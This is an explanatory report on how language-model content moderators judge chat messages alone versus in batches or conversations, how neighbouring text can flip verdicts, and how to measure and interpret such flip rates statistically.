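# Context effects in language-model chat moderation: messages judged alone and among other messages

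## How a language model is shown the messages it moderates

Content moderation means deciding which messages posted on a platform break its rules. Platforms have long divided this work between paid reviewers and small purpose-built classifiers, and many now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of it. In this report, a *moderator* is a language model that decides whether a message breaks a set of rules, and a person who does the same work is a human moderator. The message being judged is the *target*, and the moderator's decision is the *verdict*, which is usually either to flag the message or to let it pass.

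Whoever writes the software decides what to show the moderator besides the target message. This may be nothing, the conversation the message came from, or two dozen messages by strangers. The same message can get different verdicts under these arrangements because of what goes into the moderator and how it produces its answer.

### A policy, a message and an answer

A moderator generates text in response to a prompt, which normally contains a written policy, one or more messages, and a request for an answer in a fixed form. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable moderators, contrasts this design with traditional safety classifiers, which engineers train on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. These classifiers never receive the policy itself, so they have to learn the rule from the examples and must be retrained when the rule changes.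 With a language model, the platform only has to edit the policy.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its more flexible policy-reading models, and reasoning through a policy for every message takes a lot of computing. In some areas, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to its internal moderator.

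A policy can be very short. In sample code from Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, the whole policy is a ban on requests for credentials or secret keys, and the message to judge is a request for a production API key. The model answers with a 1 or a 0 with a category name. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists twelve categories, from child exploitation to violent crimes. It has the model return a JSON object (plain text with named fields that a program can read) containing a yes-or-no field for the violation, the categories violated and an optional explanation. A variant has the model return a risk level from 0 to 3, so that a platform can automatically block the worst messages and refer users who send many medium-risk ones to human review.

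In one of the guide's examples, the wording around a message changes the verdict. When the prompt gives only the names of the categories, the model passes the comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" If the prompt also defines "Specialized Advice" as including financial advice, the same model marks the same comment as a violation. This is hard to call an error, because the change follows from a rule that the platform chose to spell out, although the guide had earlier listed the comment as an example of acceptable content.

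### Why surrounding text can reach a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the whole prompt and the answer it has written so far. It then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Under *greedy decoding* it always picks the most probable token.

The model gives its verdict as one or more tokens. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early moderator of this kind, whose answer must begin with a line reading "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of the first token serves as the classifier's score. A small change in this probability can therefore change the verdict. If surrounding text raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.52, the verdict under greedy decoding changes from pass to flag. A target whose verdict differs between two presentations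 is called a *flip*.

Now suppose that the prompt holds 25 messages and asks for a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, a study of what happens when many items share a prompt, set out the consequence as a product of probabilities. Write x for the texts of all 25 messages and y₁ to y₂₅ for the verdicts in the order in which the model writes them. Then

p(y₁, …, y₂₅ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y₂₅ | x, y₁, …, y₂₄).

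Every factor contains the whole of x, so when the model writes its verdict on the twelfth message, it has read the other 24 messages, including the thirteen that come later in the list, and its own eleven earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar call these two influences the text channel and the verdict channel. The model also reads any reasoning it has written before the verdict.

A model could learn to disregard the other messages, but nothing in its construction guarantees separability, the property that a verdict depends on the target alone. An instruction to judge each item by itself does not guarantee it either, because the instruction is only more text in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar included such an instruction when they had models grade students' answers, and the grades still changed depending on the other answers in the list.

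### Four presentations of one chat

In an invented chat between members of a gaming club, Ana writes that the final starts at seven tomorrow. Ben replies that his team has not lost all season. Ana answers, "You're dead tomorrow." That last message is the target, and a platform could present it to a moderator in at least four ways.

When the target message is shown alone, the prompt contains only the policy and "You're dead tomorrow", so the moderator has no information about the final. This is the first arrangement for which Anthropic gives code. A function puts one message in the prompt and returns one verdict, and a loop calls the function separately for each comment.

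**The prompt marks the target message and includes the preceding ones as context.** The model receives all three messages but judges only the last. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives such a template for Llama Guard 4, a moderator built for conversations between a person and an AI agent. The template contains the policy, then the conversation, then an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message of the user or the agent. Meta requires the prompt to leave out the agent's reply when checking the user's message, and to include the user's message when checking the reply. Mistral AI trained its moderator specifically to classify the last message in the context of its conversation. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* also describes a separate endpoint (an address to which software sends requests) for raw text without a conversation.

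Commercial chat services also let customers choose whether the model sees earlier messages. Moderation API's *Context awareness for message moderation* describes a setting that retrieves the latest messages from the same conversation, thread or game room whenever a new message arrives. This can catch people who send a phone number one digit at a time over eight messages, with the eighth being flagged. Better Messages' *AI Content Moderation*, the documentation for a website chat plugin, describes a setting for including 0 to 20 previous messages and recommends 5 to 10. The site owner can also describe the site in a sentence or two, so that the moderator does not treat flirting on a dating site as harassment.

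A moderation service may not use every message it receives. Inworld's *Create chat moderation* documents a service that accepts a list of chat messages but by default processes only the last one. Developers can set it to process the last few messages or all of them, but it then returns a single combined result for the conversation, which does not identify the message that caused it.

**Many messages in one prompt.** In *in-context batching*, the prompt holds a numbered list of messages, and the model gives a verdict on each. "You're dead tomorrow" might be twelfth, between a question about bread flour and a complaint about a late parcel. The other messages are the target's *neighbours*, and its position in the list is its *slot*. Ana's and Ben's earlier messages may be in the same list, in a different prompt, or in no prompt at all, depending on how the software fills its lists.

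Anthropic gives code for this arrangement too, and recommends considering it to reduce costs where a platform does not need moderation in real time. It saves money because the platform sends the instructions once per batch instead of with every post. In its guide, Anthropic estimates the cost for a platform with a billion posts a month by assuming 100 characters per post and counting only the posts. But the policy and request in the sample prompt are several times as long as such a post, and a platform that judges every post alone sends them a billion times. Anthropic adds that larger batches might slightly lower quality and that finding a good size may take some experiment. It gives no figure for the loss, and does not mention that individual verdicts could change while overall quality stays about the same.

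The form of the answer differs between systems, and it affects whether earlier verdicts can influence later ones. Xie and Alanwar asked for a digit for every message, so each verdict became part of the context for the next. In Anthropic's sample code, the model lists only the violations and a message passes if it is left out, so the only earlier verdicts in the context are flags. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect of neighbouring messages in a moderation system for Chinese video comments that sent 16 comments per request. The model in that system judged each comment separately against the shared text, so the other comments could influence a verdict but the other verdicts could not.

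Software can send the moderator **one message per turn in a running conversation**. It gives the policy once, at the start of the session. It then sends Ana's first message and gets a verdict, sends Ben's message and gets a verdict, and sends "You're dead tomorrow". Anthropic's guide has no code for this arrangement, but a developer can end up with it just by leaving a session open. The messages can come from different chats. If a session takes whatever the platform receives next, Ana's message might follow a hundred harmless remarks from other rooms. Placing target messages among others, usually benign ones, is called *interleaving*, and it can happen in a list as well as in a conversation. Xie and Alanwar did not test verdicts given one at a time in a conversation, and they warn that this arrangement may behave differently from a list.

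The table shows what the model has read, besides the policy and the target, by the time it writes its verdict on Ana's last message.

| Presentation | Other messages | Its own earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | None | None |
| Marked target with context | Preceding messages from the same chat | None |
| In-context batching | Everything in the list, before and after the target | Those it has written so far in this answer |
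| Running conversation | The messages of all earlier turns | One for each earlier turn |

### Three meanings of "batch"

The word "batch" is confusing here because engineers use it for three different things, only one of which involves showing the moderator other people's messages.

In-context batching, described above, is the one that does.

The second kind of batching is a way of delivering requests. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes Message Batches, a service that lets a developer submit up to 100,000 requests at once and collect the results later, mostly within an hour, at half the usual price. The service handles each request independently, and Anthropic names content moderation among its uses. If every request contains one message, each target is still judged alone, however many requests are submitted together. The two kinds can be combined, since a single request may contain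 a list of 25 messages. Anthropic uses the phrase "batch processing" for both. It is the title of the page on Message Batches, and it appears in the heading under which the moderation guide recommends putting many messages in one prompt. A developer who wants cheaper moderation and can wait for the results could follow either page, but only the guide's method lets one user's message affect the verdict on another's.

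In the third meaning, a chip that runs a language model works on many requests at the same time, often from different customers. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* explains how software reschedules this group at every step of generation, so that a new request joins as soon as another finishes. No text passes between the requests, but the grouping can alter an answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models give varying answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model always take the most probable token. It attributes this variation to the number of other requests the chip is processing at the same time.

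LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains the arithmetic behind this. Computers round the numbers they add, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and the size of the group determines how the chip splits its sums. The resulting differences are tiny and mostly matter when two possible verdicts are nearly tied, in which case they can change the verdict.

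Software can remove this last effect. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a mode, still in beta, that makes a model's output independent of the size of the group and the order of the requests in it. The mode does not remove the influence of other messages in the same prompt. A moderator using it would give the same verdicts each time it received the same list, but could still judge a message differently if the rest of the list changed.

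### Two opposite failures

A moderator that ignores relevant context can flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones. Judged alone, "You're dead tomorrow" looks like a threat, but flagging it would punish Ana for teasing a rival before a match. Moderation API gives the example of a user who asks for the worst thing anyone knows and gets the reply "European people", which is an insult only as an answer to that question. In the split phone number example, no single message contains the violation.

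The moderator can also make mistakes by letting irrelevant text affect its verdict. Suppose Ana's message appears in a list with a dozen violent threats from strangers, and the moderator allows it because it looks mild by comparison. Now suppose the same message follows a long run of messages about baking, and the moderator flags it because it stands out. Ana said the same thing to the same person in both cases, but the verdict changed because of what other people happened to post.

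Giving the moderator more text makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely, while judging every message alone does the reverse. The choice of presentation also does not always separate relevant text from irrelevant text. In a busy chat room, the ten preceding messages may belong to three different discussions. If the moderator works through Ana's chat one turn at a time, Ben's boast is good evidence of what she meant by "dead", but the moderator's own verdict on that boast is not evidence about Ana. The model reads both in the same transcript before it answers.

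## How to test whether a verdict depends on surrounding text

In the basic test, a moderator judges the same target messages presented in two ways. The share of targets whose verdict changes is the *flip rate*. If a moderator judges 1,000 targets alone and then again among benign messages, and 140 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 14%. The test doesn't require knowing which verdicts were right, so a platform can run it on unlabelled messages from its own traffic.

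The 14% is harder to interpret. Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the platform had run the first presentation twice. Other changes may have been correct, because the surrounding text showed what the target message meant.

### Separability and order invariance

A *separable* moderator gives a message the same verdict regardless of its neighbours, their order or the message's slot. Xie and Alanwar define this for lists of one fixed length. A test that starts with the target message alone also has to count having no neighbours as one of the possible surroundings.

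*Order invariance* is weaker than separability. It requires only that reordering the same messages leaves every verdict unchanged. A moderator that reads 25 messages and always flags the five most aggressive is order-invariant, because it flags the same five however the list is shuffled. But it is not separable, because a target that ranked tenth may rank third when its neighbours are replaced with milder messages, and the moderator would then flag it.

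Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, put the same distinction into a formula for models that score several documents in one prompt. Write f_B(x, π) for the scores that a model gives to a set of documents x, shown B at a time in the order π. Then

f_B(x, π) = μ_B(x) + δ_B(x, π),

where μ_B is the average over all orders and δ_B is whatever one particular order adds. Order invariance means that δ_B is always zero. The average score in a shared prompt can still differ from the score the document gets alone, and Frohmann and colleagues call this difference, μ_B − μ_1, the width effect. Separability needs both to be zero. A platform that shuffles its lists and sees no flips has therefore checked only δ_B.

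### Running the comparison

The result depends heavily on which messages are tested. A moderator will probably flag a death threat with a home address whatever messages surround it, so the test also needs borderline messages. A person's idea of borderline is a poor guide to the model's. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested how 12 models answered yes-or-no questions alone and after earlier turns of a conversation, including questions about whether forum comments were appropriate. When the model judged items alone, it gave the same answer every time for 79% of those that Temkit had labelled ambiguous.

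It is safer to identify borderline target messages from the moderator's own behaviour, by repeating each judgement several times or reading the probability of a flag. Xie and Alanwar count a model as unsure when this probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The test should still include ordinary messages, with their results reported separately. Suppose a tenth of a platform's messages are borderline and their verdicts flip 30% of the time, while verdicts on the rest flip 4% of the time. The flip rate across all traffic is then 6.6%, and a test on borderline messages alone would overstate it more than fourfold.

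Next, the moderator judges each target alone. The policy, wording and answer format should be the same as in the later prompts, so that only the surrounding text differs. Xie and Alanwar used one template throughout.

The moderator then judges the same targets among benign messages. These should come from other conversations, and people should have checked that they are harmless. For one set of neighbours, Xie and Alanwar used only comments that every annotator had rated as not hate speech. The test needs several arrangements, because the result of any one may depend on an odd neighbour or an unusual position. In their main experiment, Xie and Alanwar used other targets as neighbours. They tested 2,000 items per task alone and in lists of 25, randomly dividing the items into lists three times. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) inserted encyclopedia passages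 into requests that a moderator was screening for a chatbot, and drew five random sets for each request when they tested unrelated passages.

Testing each target in several arrangements also shows more exactly how much its verdict depends on the surrounding text. If the moderator flags a target in a share p of all possible arrangements, two random arrangements give it different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p = 0.5 and 18% when p = 0.1. The average of this probability over all targets is the expected flip rate between two random arrangements.

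That rate does not measure how verdicts differ between judging a message alone and judging it in a list. A moderator might flag a target alone but pass it in every list. Its verdict would then never change from one list to another, even though it always changed between the two presentations. The results should include both rates.

The last set of runs repeats each condition unchanged. The flip rate between a run and its repeat is the *noise floor*. Xie and Alanwar also measured flip rates after changes that should not matter. They renamed the message labels from "c0" to "m0", reworded the instruction, and sent the same prompts through the chip one at a time. They compared the effect of new neighbours with the largest of these flip rates, including the noise floor. For two further tasks, they decided before the runs that the effect had to exceed this baseline by 2 percentage points even at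 the lower end of the difference's 95% interval.

Suppose the moderator flags a target message with probability p when judging it alone and with probability q when judging it in one fixed list, and that runs are independent. The flip rate, which is the probability that the two verdicts differ, is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Verdicts also differ between repeated runs of the same condition, with probability 2p(1 − p) for two runs alone and 2q(1 − q) for two runs of the list. Subtracting the average of these two noise floors from the flip rate leaves exactly (p − q)².

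If the moderator flags a target in 40% of runs alone and 60% of runs in the list, the flip rate is 52% and both noise floors are 48%. The neighbours raise the chance of a flag by 20 points, but the flip rate exceeds the noise floors by only 4 points. When answers vary this much, running each condition many times and comparing the shares of flags is better. Temkit did this with ten runs per condition.

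### When the verdict should change

A flip rate of zero is the right goal only if the surrounding text is irrelevant. She et al. state that they require the same verdict with and without the inserted passages because the passages do not change whether the request is safe.

Text from the target's own conversation often fails that condition. *CST* (2026), a paper on sorting online discussions by risk, gives the example of "I agree.", which supports removal when it answers a call for exclusion and opposes it when it answers an objection. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that the same chat message can be harmless in one conversation and part of grooming in another, so the researchers grouped messages into conversations of 50 lines before labelling them.

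A full test needs two arms. In the first, the tester adds filler around the message and expects the moderator's verdict to stay the same. In the second, the tester adds relevant conversation and expects the verdict to move in a particular direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents a general method for testing language software, calls the first kind of test an *invariance test* and the second a *directional expectation test*.

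The table applies both to Ana's message from the gaming club, "You're dead tomorrow."

| Other messages in the prompt | Verdict to expect from a context-aware moderator |
|---|---|
| None | Flag or pass, depending on how the policy treats unclear threats |
| 24 unrelated messages about baking and parcels | The same as alone |
| Ana's and Ben's earlier messages about the final | Pass |
| The messages about the final and the 24 unrelated ones | Pass |

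The last row combines the arms by treating the target message and its conversation as one unit, which must be separable from everything else.

The test needs both arms. A moderator that ignores all context has a flip rate of exactly zero in the filler arm, because adding 24 messages about baking cannot change a verdict that depends only on the target's words. A filter that flags every message containing the word "dead" would get the same perfect result, but it would also wrongly flag Ana's message in the third row. A moderator that allows nearly everything once a prompt is long would get the third row right for the wrong reason. The filler arm would reveal this if the moderator flagged Ana's message when judging it alone.

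The filler arm needs no labels, but for the relevant arm someone has to decide which verdicts should change. The usual method is to have one group of people label the targets alone and another label them with their conversation. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) did this for 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions. No one could join both groups, because a person who had seen the conversation could not then judge the comment without it. In early trials, labelers tended to ignore the context when it included many earlier comments, so the researchers showed only the previous comment and the discussion title, and asked whether the previous comment was more, less or equally toxic compared with the target.

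The group without context labeled 11 comments toxic and the group with context labeled 16, a rise of 2 percentage points. But 9 comments were labeled toxic only with context and 4 only without it, so 13 labels, or 5.2%, changed.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on 10,000 posts, and 94.7% kept the same label. A moderator that reproduced the no-context labels perfectly, without using the conversation, would therefore match the in-context labels on 94.7% of these posts. With randomly chosen targets, the relevant arm would hardly distinguish such a moderator from one that uses conversations well. The tester has to look for targets like "Keep the hell out", the paper's example of a reply to the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Xenos and colleagues trained a model to find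 such posts. Its 250 highest-ranked posts, out of about two million, included clearly more context-sensitive ones than 250 random posts did.

Human labels can also differ between groups of raters who see the same text, and neither study measured this variation directly. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used two different groups of three raters per comment, while Xenos and colleagues compared the original ten raters per post with five new ones. A second group without context would have shown how many labels change because of the raters alone. Until someone adds one, the safest targets are those with a large shift, such as a post that 70% of raters called toxic without the previous post and none called toxic with it.

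### Why accuracy cannot replace the comparison

Platforms that have labelled messages usually test a new arrangement by checking whether accuracy drops. This can miss a large number of changed verdicts. Write e_A and e_B for the shares of verdicts that are wrong under presentations A and B, and e_AB for the share of targets on which both verdicts are wrong. If the two verdicts on a target differ, and the only choices are flag and pass, exactly one of them is wrong. The flips are therefore the errors that occur under A only, e_A − e_AB, plus those that occur under B only, e_B − e_AB. Together they give the formula that Xie and Alanwar prove:

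flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

Suppose a moderator judges 1,000 messages twice, first with each message on its own and then with each among other messages. It gets 200 (20%) wrong each time, and 130 (13%) are wrong both times. Another 70 are wrong only when judged alone, and 70 only when judged among other messages. So 140 verdicts change with the surrounding text, even though accuracy is 80% both times.

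The two accuracy figures do not determine how many errors overlap. With 20% errors in each condition, the flip rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the errors coincide, to 40%, if none do. The formula does not work for a risk scale from 0 to 3. Two ratings can both be wrong and still differ, so a count based on errors would miss some changes.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports a real case from a different task. Models decided from titles and abstracts which scientific papers belonged in a review, first one paper at a time and then in lists of 20. In one review of 2,048 papers, a Llama model's overall score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant papers, rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it worked in lists. But 101 papers moved from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those moves were correct. Counting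 changes in both directions, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse.

Models with similar ranking quality can differ in how much their selections depend on document order. Frohmann and colleagues compared five trained models whose ranking quality was within 0.010 of each other. When they shuffled the documents and kept those above a cutoff, the sets each model kept overlapped by 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable.

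Xie and Alanwar suggest why scores can look steady while verdicts flip. In their model, the moderator reaches each verdict by comparing a hidden score with a threshold. Let D be the share of the variation in these scores that comes from a new arrangement. When D is small and the threshold is in the middle of the scores, the flip rate is about √(2D)/π. An arrangement that contributes 1% of the variation flips about 4.5% of verdicts, and one that contributes 10% flips about 14%.

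AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the same kind of model, the extra variation lowers AUROC in proportion to D itself, so a small D barely changes AUROC. The model makes the simplifying assumption that surrounding text moves every message's score by a similar amount.

### Testing for a net shift

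The flip rate does not show whether a moderator has become stricter or more lenient. Suppose the moderator in the example flagged 400 of the 1,000 messages when it judged them alone. When it judged them among other messages, it dropped 110 of those flags and added 30 new ones.

| | Flagged among others | Passed among others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged alone | 290 | 110 | 400 |
| Passed alone | 30 | 570 | 600 |
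| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The flag rate falls from 40% to 32%, but accuracy could stay the same. For example, the change could create 70 errors, by dropping 55 correct flags and adding 15 mistaken ones, while removing 70 others.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a shift. It uses only the 140 flips, not the 860 messages whose verdicts stayed the same. If the surrounding text had no effect on strictness, a flip would be equally likely in either direction. The exact version of the test calculates how often 140 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 110 to 30, which is less than once in a billion. A quick approximation divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives 80² / 140, or about 46. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level.

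Ordinary run-to-run noise adds flips equally in both directions, so it cannot produce a net shift by itself. But McNemar's test would have found no effect if the 140 flips had split 70 to 70, even though just as many people would have received a different verdict. Hida and colleagues therefore reported the flip rate and the net shift alongside the test result.

### Mistakes in the design

Tests most often lack a noise floor, a measure of how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run again. Hida and colleagues found that adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant papers to the list prompts left all 6,642 of the Llama model's decisions unchanged, which is indirect evidence that decisions on lists vary little at random. They acknowledge that only repeated calls could measure the noise in the comparison between single papers and lists.

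Testing only clear-cut targets understates how much verdicts depend on surrounding text. Xie and Alanwar tested their models on harmful comments and on star ratings of business reviews, which were an easy task for the models. Changing the other items in the batch changed far fewer decisions on the reviews than on the comments. Someone who had tested only the reviews might have concluded that batching was safe for moderation.

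Flips are hard to interpret when the prompt does not specify which message to judge. She et al. put the inserted passages and the user's request into one message and originally asked for a verdict on the whole message, so a moderator that took the passages into account was following instructions. Flips remained when they later told the moderators to ignore the passages. Xie and Alanwar's prompt for harmful comments refers to "each comment" but, unlike their prompts for the other two tasks, does not state that each item stands on its own, so a model could reasonably have treated the list as a thread.

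Testers can check whether the model has lost track of which message it is judging. In an earlier study of Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar quoted the target comment in the question and checked that the model could copy it word for word. The neighbouring comments still affected the verdicts, so losing track of the target cannot be the whole explanation.

The test should also account for answers that the software cannot read, because their number may differ between conditions. Temkit could not extract a yes or no from 9.7% of the answers given alone, against 6.3% to 7.4% of those given after earlier turns. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations, but it would have been only 0.025 if every unreadable answer had gone the way that made the effect smallest.

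Finally, many statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but verdicts on messages that share a prompt are not. In a list of 25, a strange first message can affect the 24 verdicts after it. A test of 1,000 targets in lists of that length has only 40 separate prompts. Hida and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests assume independence and may therefore understate the uncertainty.

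The more closely results within a group resemble each other, the less information each one adds. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation within the group. If r is 0.1 in lists of 25, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 targets provide about as much information as 294 independent ones.

Reusing the same targets causes a similar problem. Temkit had 8,387 comparisons from only 63 test items, and estimated that they were worth about 870 independent comparisons. For content moderation, which had 21 of the items, the effect was highly significant when Temkit treated the comparisons as independent, but resampling whole items gave a 95% interval of −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero.

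The same kind of resampling works for shared prompts. The tester repeatedly draws whole lists at random, with replacement, recalculates the flip rate each time and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. McNemar's test needs a similar change when targets share lists. The tester can subtract the number of flags dropped from the number added in each of the 40 lists, then test whether the average of those 40 differences is different from zero.

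## When the conversation should change the verdict

A tester who shows a model a message in its real conversation must know beforehand which verdicts should change, and human judgements are the only standard available. Researchers who have collected such judgements agree that context changes some labels, but disagree about how many and about whether people who see the conversation become stricter or more lenient.

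### How often people change a label

In the forum studies by Pavlopoulos and colleagues and Xenos and colleagues, about one label in twenty changed when raters saw the *parent*, the comment that the target replies to. Context matters more than this figure suggests, because most forum comments are harmless whatever they reply to, and including them lowers the rate.

Context matters much more when we count only the toxic comments. Of the 250 comments in the study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, raters who saw the parent comment called 16 toxic, but raters who did not see it had called nine of those 16 non-toxic. A moderator that reproduced the no-context labels would miss more than half of the toxic comments. Sixteen comments are too few to estimate the share precisely (a 95% interval runs from about 30% to 80%), and ordinary disagreement between raters may account for some of the nine.

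The parent comment can change a label in either direction. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "Great argument!", which seems like praise until the reader learns that it replies to a comment calling someone inherently stupid. In Xenos and colleagues' data, 37% of raters who saw "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" alone called it toxic, compared with 80% of those who had also read the parent comment.

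It is less clear whether context more often makes raters stricter or more lenient. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that it made them stricter, and found the same in a larger collection, where raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without the parent and 1.5% of another 10,000 toxic with it. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with this, but it shows the opposite. When raters saw the parent, the share who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for only 9.6%. A study by Menini and colleagues also suggests that context makes raters more lenient. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) reports that the share of posts those raters called abusive dropped from 18% to 10% once they had context.

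Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the datasets. When hardly any comments in a dataset look toxic alone, context can change few labels from toxic to harmless. The kind of context also matters. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmful and benign conversations around posts about eight social groups. The added text mostly shifted labels towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards harmless for posts about the other five groups.

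The number of raters can also move the result. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, went back to nearly the same posts that Xenos and colleagues had used and counted a post as toxic when at least half of its raters called it so. By that rule, the toxic share fell from 7.2% without the parent to 1.2% with it. Some of this drop may be arithmetic. Yue and Vance count four raters for most comments in the original collection, so two toxic votes were enough, while the new raters came in fives and three had to agree. If a third of all people would find a comment toxic, four raters would give it the label 41% of the time and five raters only 21%. (Xenos and colleagues put the original number at ten per post, and with ten raters the difference disappears.)

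A platform therefore has to check on its own messages whether context makes a good moderator more lenient or stricter, since it should not expect either effect in general.

### Short messages and live chat

Chat messages may be only two or three words long, whereas forum comments are often long enough to be understood on their own. For *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 4,583 messages from the streaming site Twitch that had led human moderators to ban or suspend the sender. Three annotators then named the rule each message had broken. They first saw the message alone, then with up to two minutes of the preceding chat, and finally with the video as well.

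When the annotators saw only the message, their combined label was "non-identifiable" in 33% of cases. The chat reduced this to 8.5%, and the video to 7.5%. The number of messages labeled under the rule against mentioning other streamers rose from 32 to 476 once the annotators had read the chat. Agreement also increased, with all three annotators naming at least one rule in common for 54% of messages seen alone and 75% of messages seen with the chat.

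These figures show how little a chat message may reveal about why someone objected to it. They do not measure how often context would change a verdict, because the annotators knew that a human moderator had punished every message and were explaining those decisions rather than making their own.

*Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how often the conversation should change the verdict. For each of 500 matches of two online games, an annotator read the chat in order, marked the toxic messages and noted which were toxic only because of earlier ones. These made up half of the toxic messages in DOTA 2 and 89% of those in Call of Duty. The share for Call of Duty may be unusual, because the researchers chose matches with at least ten messages. The annotator also had to guess how a message would have looked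 alone after already reading the conversation before it.

Some of the dependence on context comes from the rules. In this study, telling a player that he is bad at the game counted as toxic only if someone repeated it constantly, so the fifth taunt can break the rule even if an identical first one did not. A moderator that judges each message alone cannot apply such a rule, however capable it is.

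### What trained classifiers gain from context

Small classifiers often don't do noticeably better when they are given the context, although they should if context decides the label for half or more of the harmful messages. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier and several ways of adding the parent comment, and found no evidence of improvement.

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four classifiers on English and Danish replies, once with the parent message and once without it. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the hateful replies and most of its flags are right. With the parent message, the F1 for hateful replies rose from 0.65 to 0.67 in one classifier and fell in the other three, in one case from 0.55 to 0.37.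 The test data should contain only about 225 hateful replies, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

In the same experiment, the classifiers also had to decide whether a reply agreed with its parent, which nobody can do reliably without reading the parent. Adding the parent raised the agreement score by only 1 or 2 points in three classifiers and lowered it in the fourth. So the lack of improvement on hate does not show that the parents were irrelevant. It seems more likely that about 6,000 training examples were too few for these classifiers to learn how a reply relates to its parent.

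Averages can also hide a benefit from context. Xenos and colleagues ran posts through Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, with and without the parent comment placed before each post. Across all posts, adding the parent made no visible difference. It reduced the error only for posts whose share of toxic votes changed by at least 20 percentage points when annotators saw the parent.

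In live chat, the gains from context look much larger. Moon and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the punished Twitch messages from ordinary ones. Its F1 was 0.70 when it read only the message and 0.91 when it also read the five messages before it. When the researchers shuffled those five messages, F1 fell to 0.88, a loss of only about an eighth of the gain. Shuffling lowered performance in every version they tried, but a classifier that relied on how the exchange unfolded should have lost much more here, since a boast before a threat explains it in a way that a boast afterwards may not.

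Oddly, the best version read the *first* five messages of the two-minute log, which in a busy stream may come hundreds of messages before the target. It scored 0.955, and shuffling lowered the score to 0.952. Moon and colleagues suggest that the real offence often happened well before the ban. The classifier could also have learned to recognise unruly moments in a stream, when human moderators are active and any message is more likely to be punished. In that case, much of the improvement would come from judging people by what others around them were saying.

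More text can also make a classifier less accurate. When Schurger-Foy and colleagues gave a basic classifier a player's own earlier messages from a DOTA 2 match, its balanced accuracy was 71%. When they gave it everyone's messages, it was 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic messages caught and the share of harmless ones passed. They think their 100 training matches were too few for the classifier to learn who had said what to whom.

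The choice of human labels affects all these comparisons. Moon and colleagues found that a classifier scored best against labels from people who had seen the same kind of input it was trained on, either single messages or messages with chat history. A platform that tests a context-aware moderator against labels made without context will therefore count some verdicts as errors even though they are correct in context.

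### Language models and the parent comment

A large language model is trained on many conversations, so it should not need thousands of labelled examples to interpret a reply. An early test seemed to confirm this. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, the rules of various Reddit communities and compared its verdicts with those of human moderators. They then took the 4,131 misjudged comments that were replies and retested them with the parent comment in the prompt. Adding the parent corrected 35% of these errors, including 40% of the false positives (comments the model flagged but moderators left up) but only 6% of the false negatives (comments the model passed but moderators removed).

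Kumar and colleagues retested only comments that their model had misjudged, so they could not measure how often adding the parent comment would turn a correct verdict into an error. Their model was right about 90% of the time on live comments. If that also held for replies, the 4,131 errors came with about 37,000 correct verdicts. Adding the parent comment fixed about 1,450 errors, so the whole gain would disappear if it also turned just 4% of the correct verdicts into errors.

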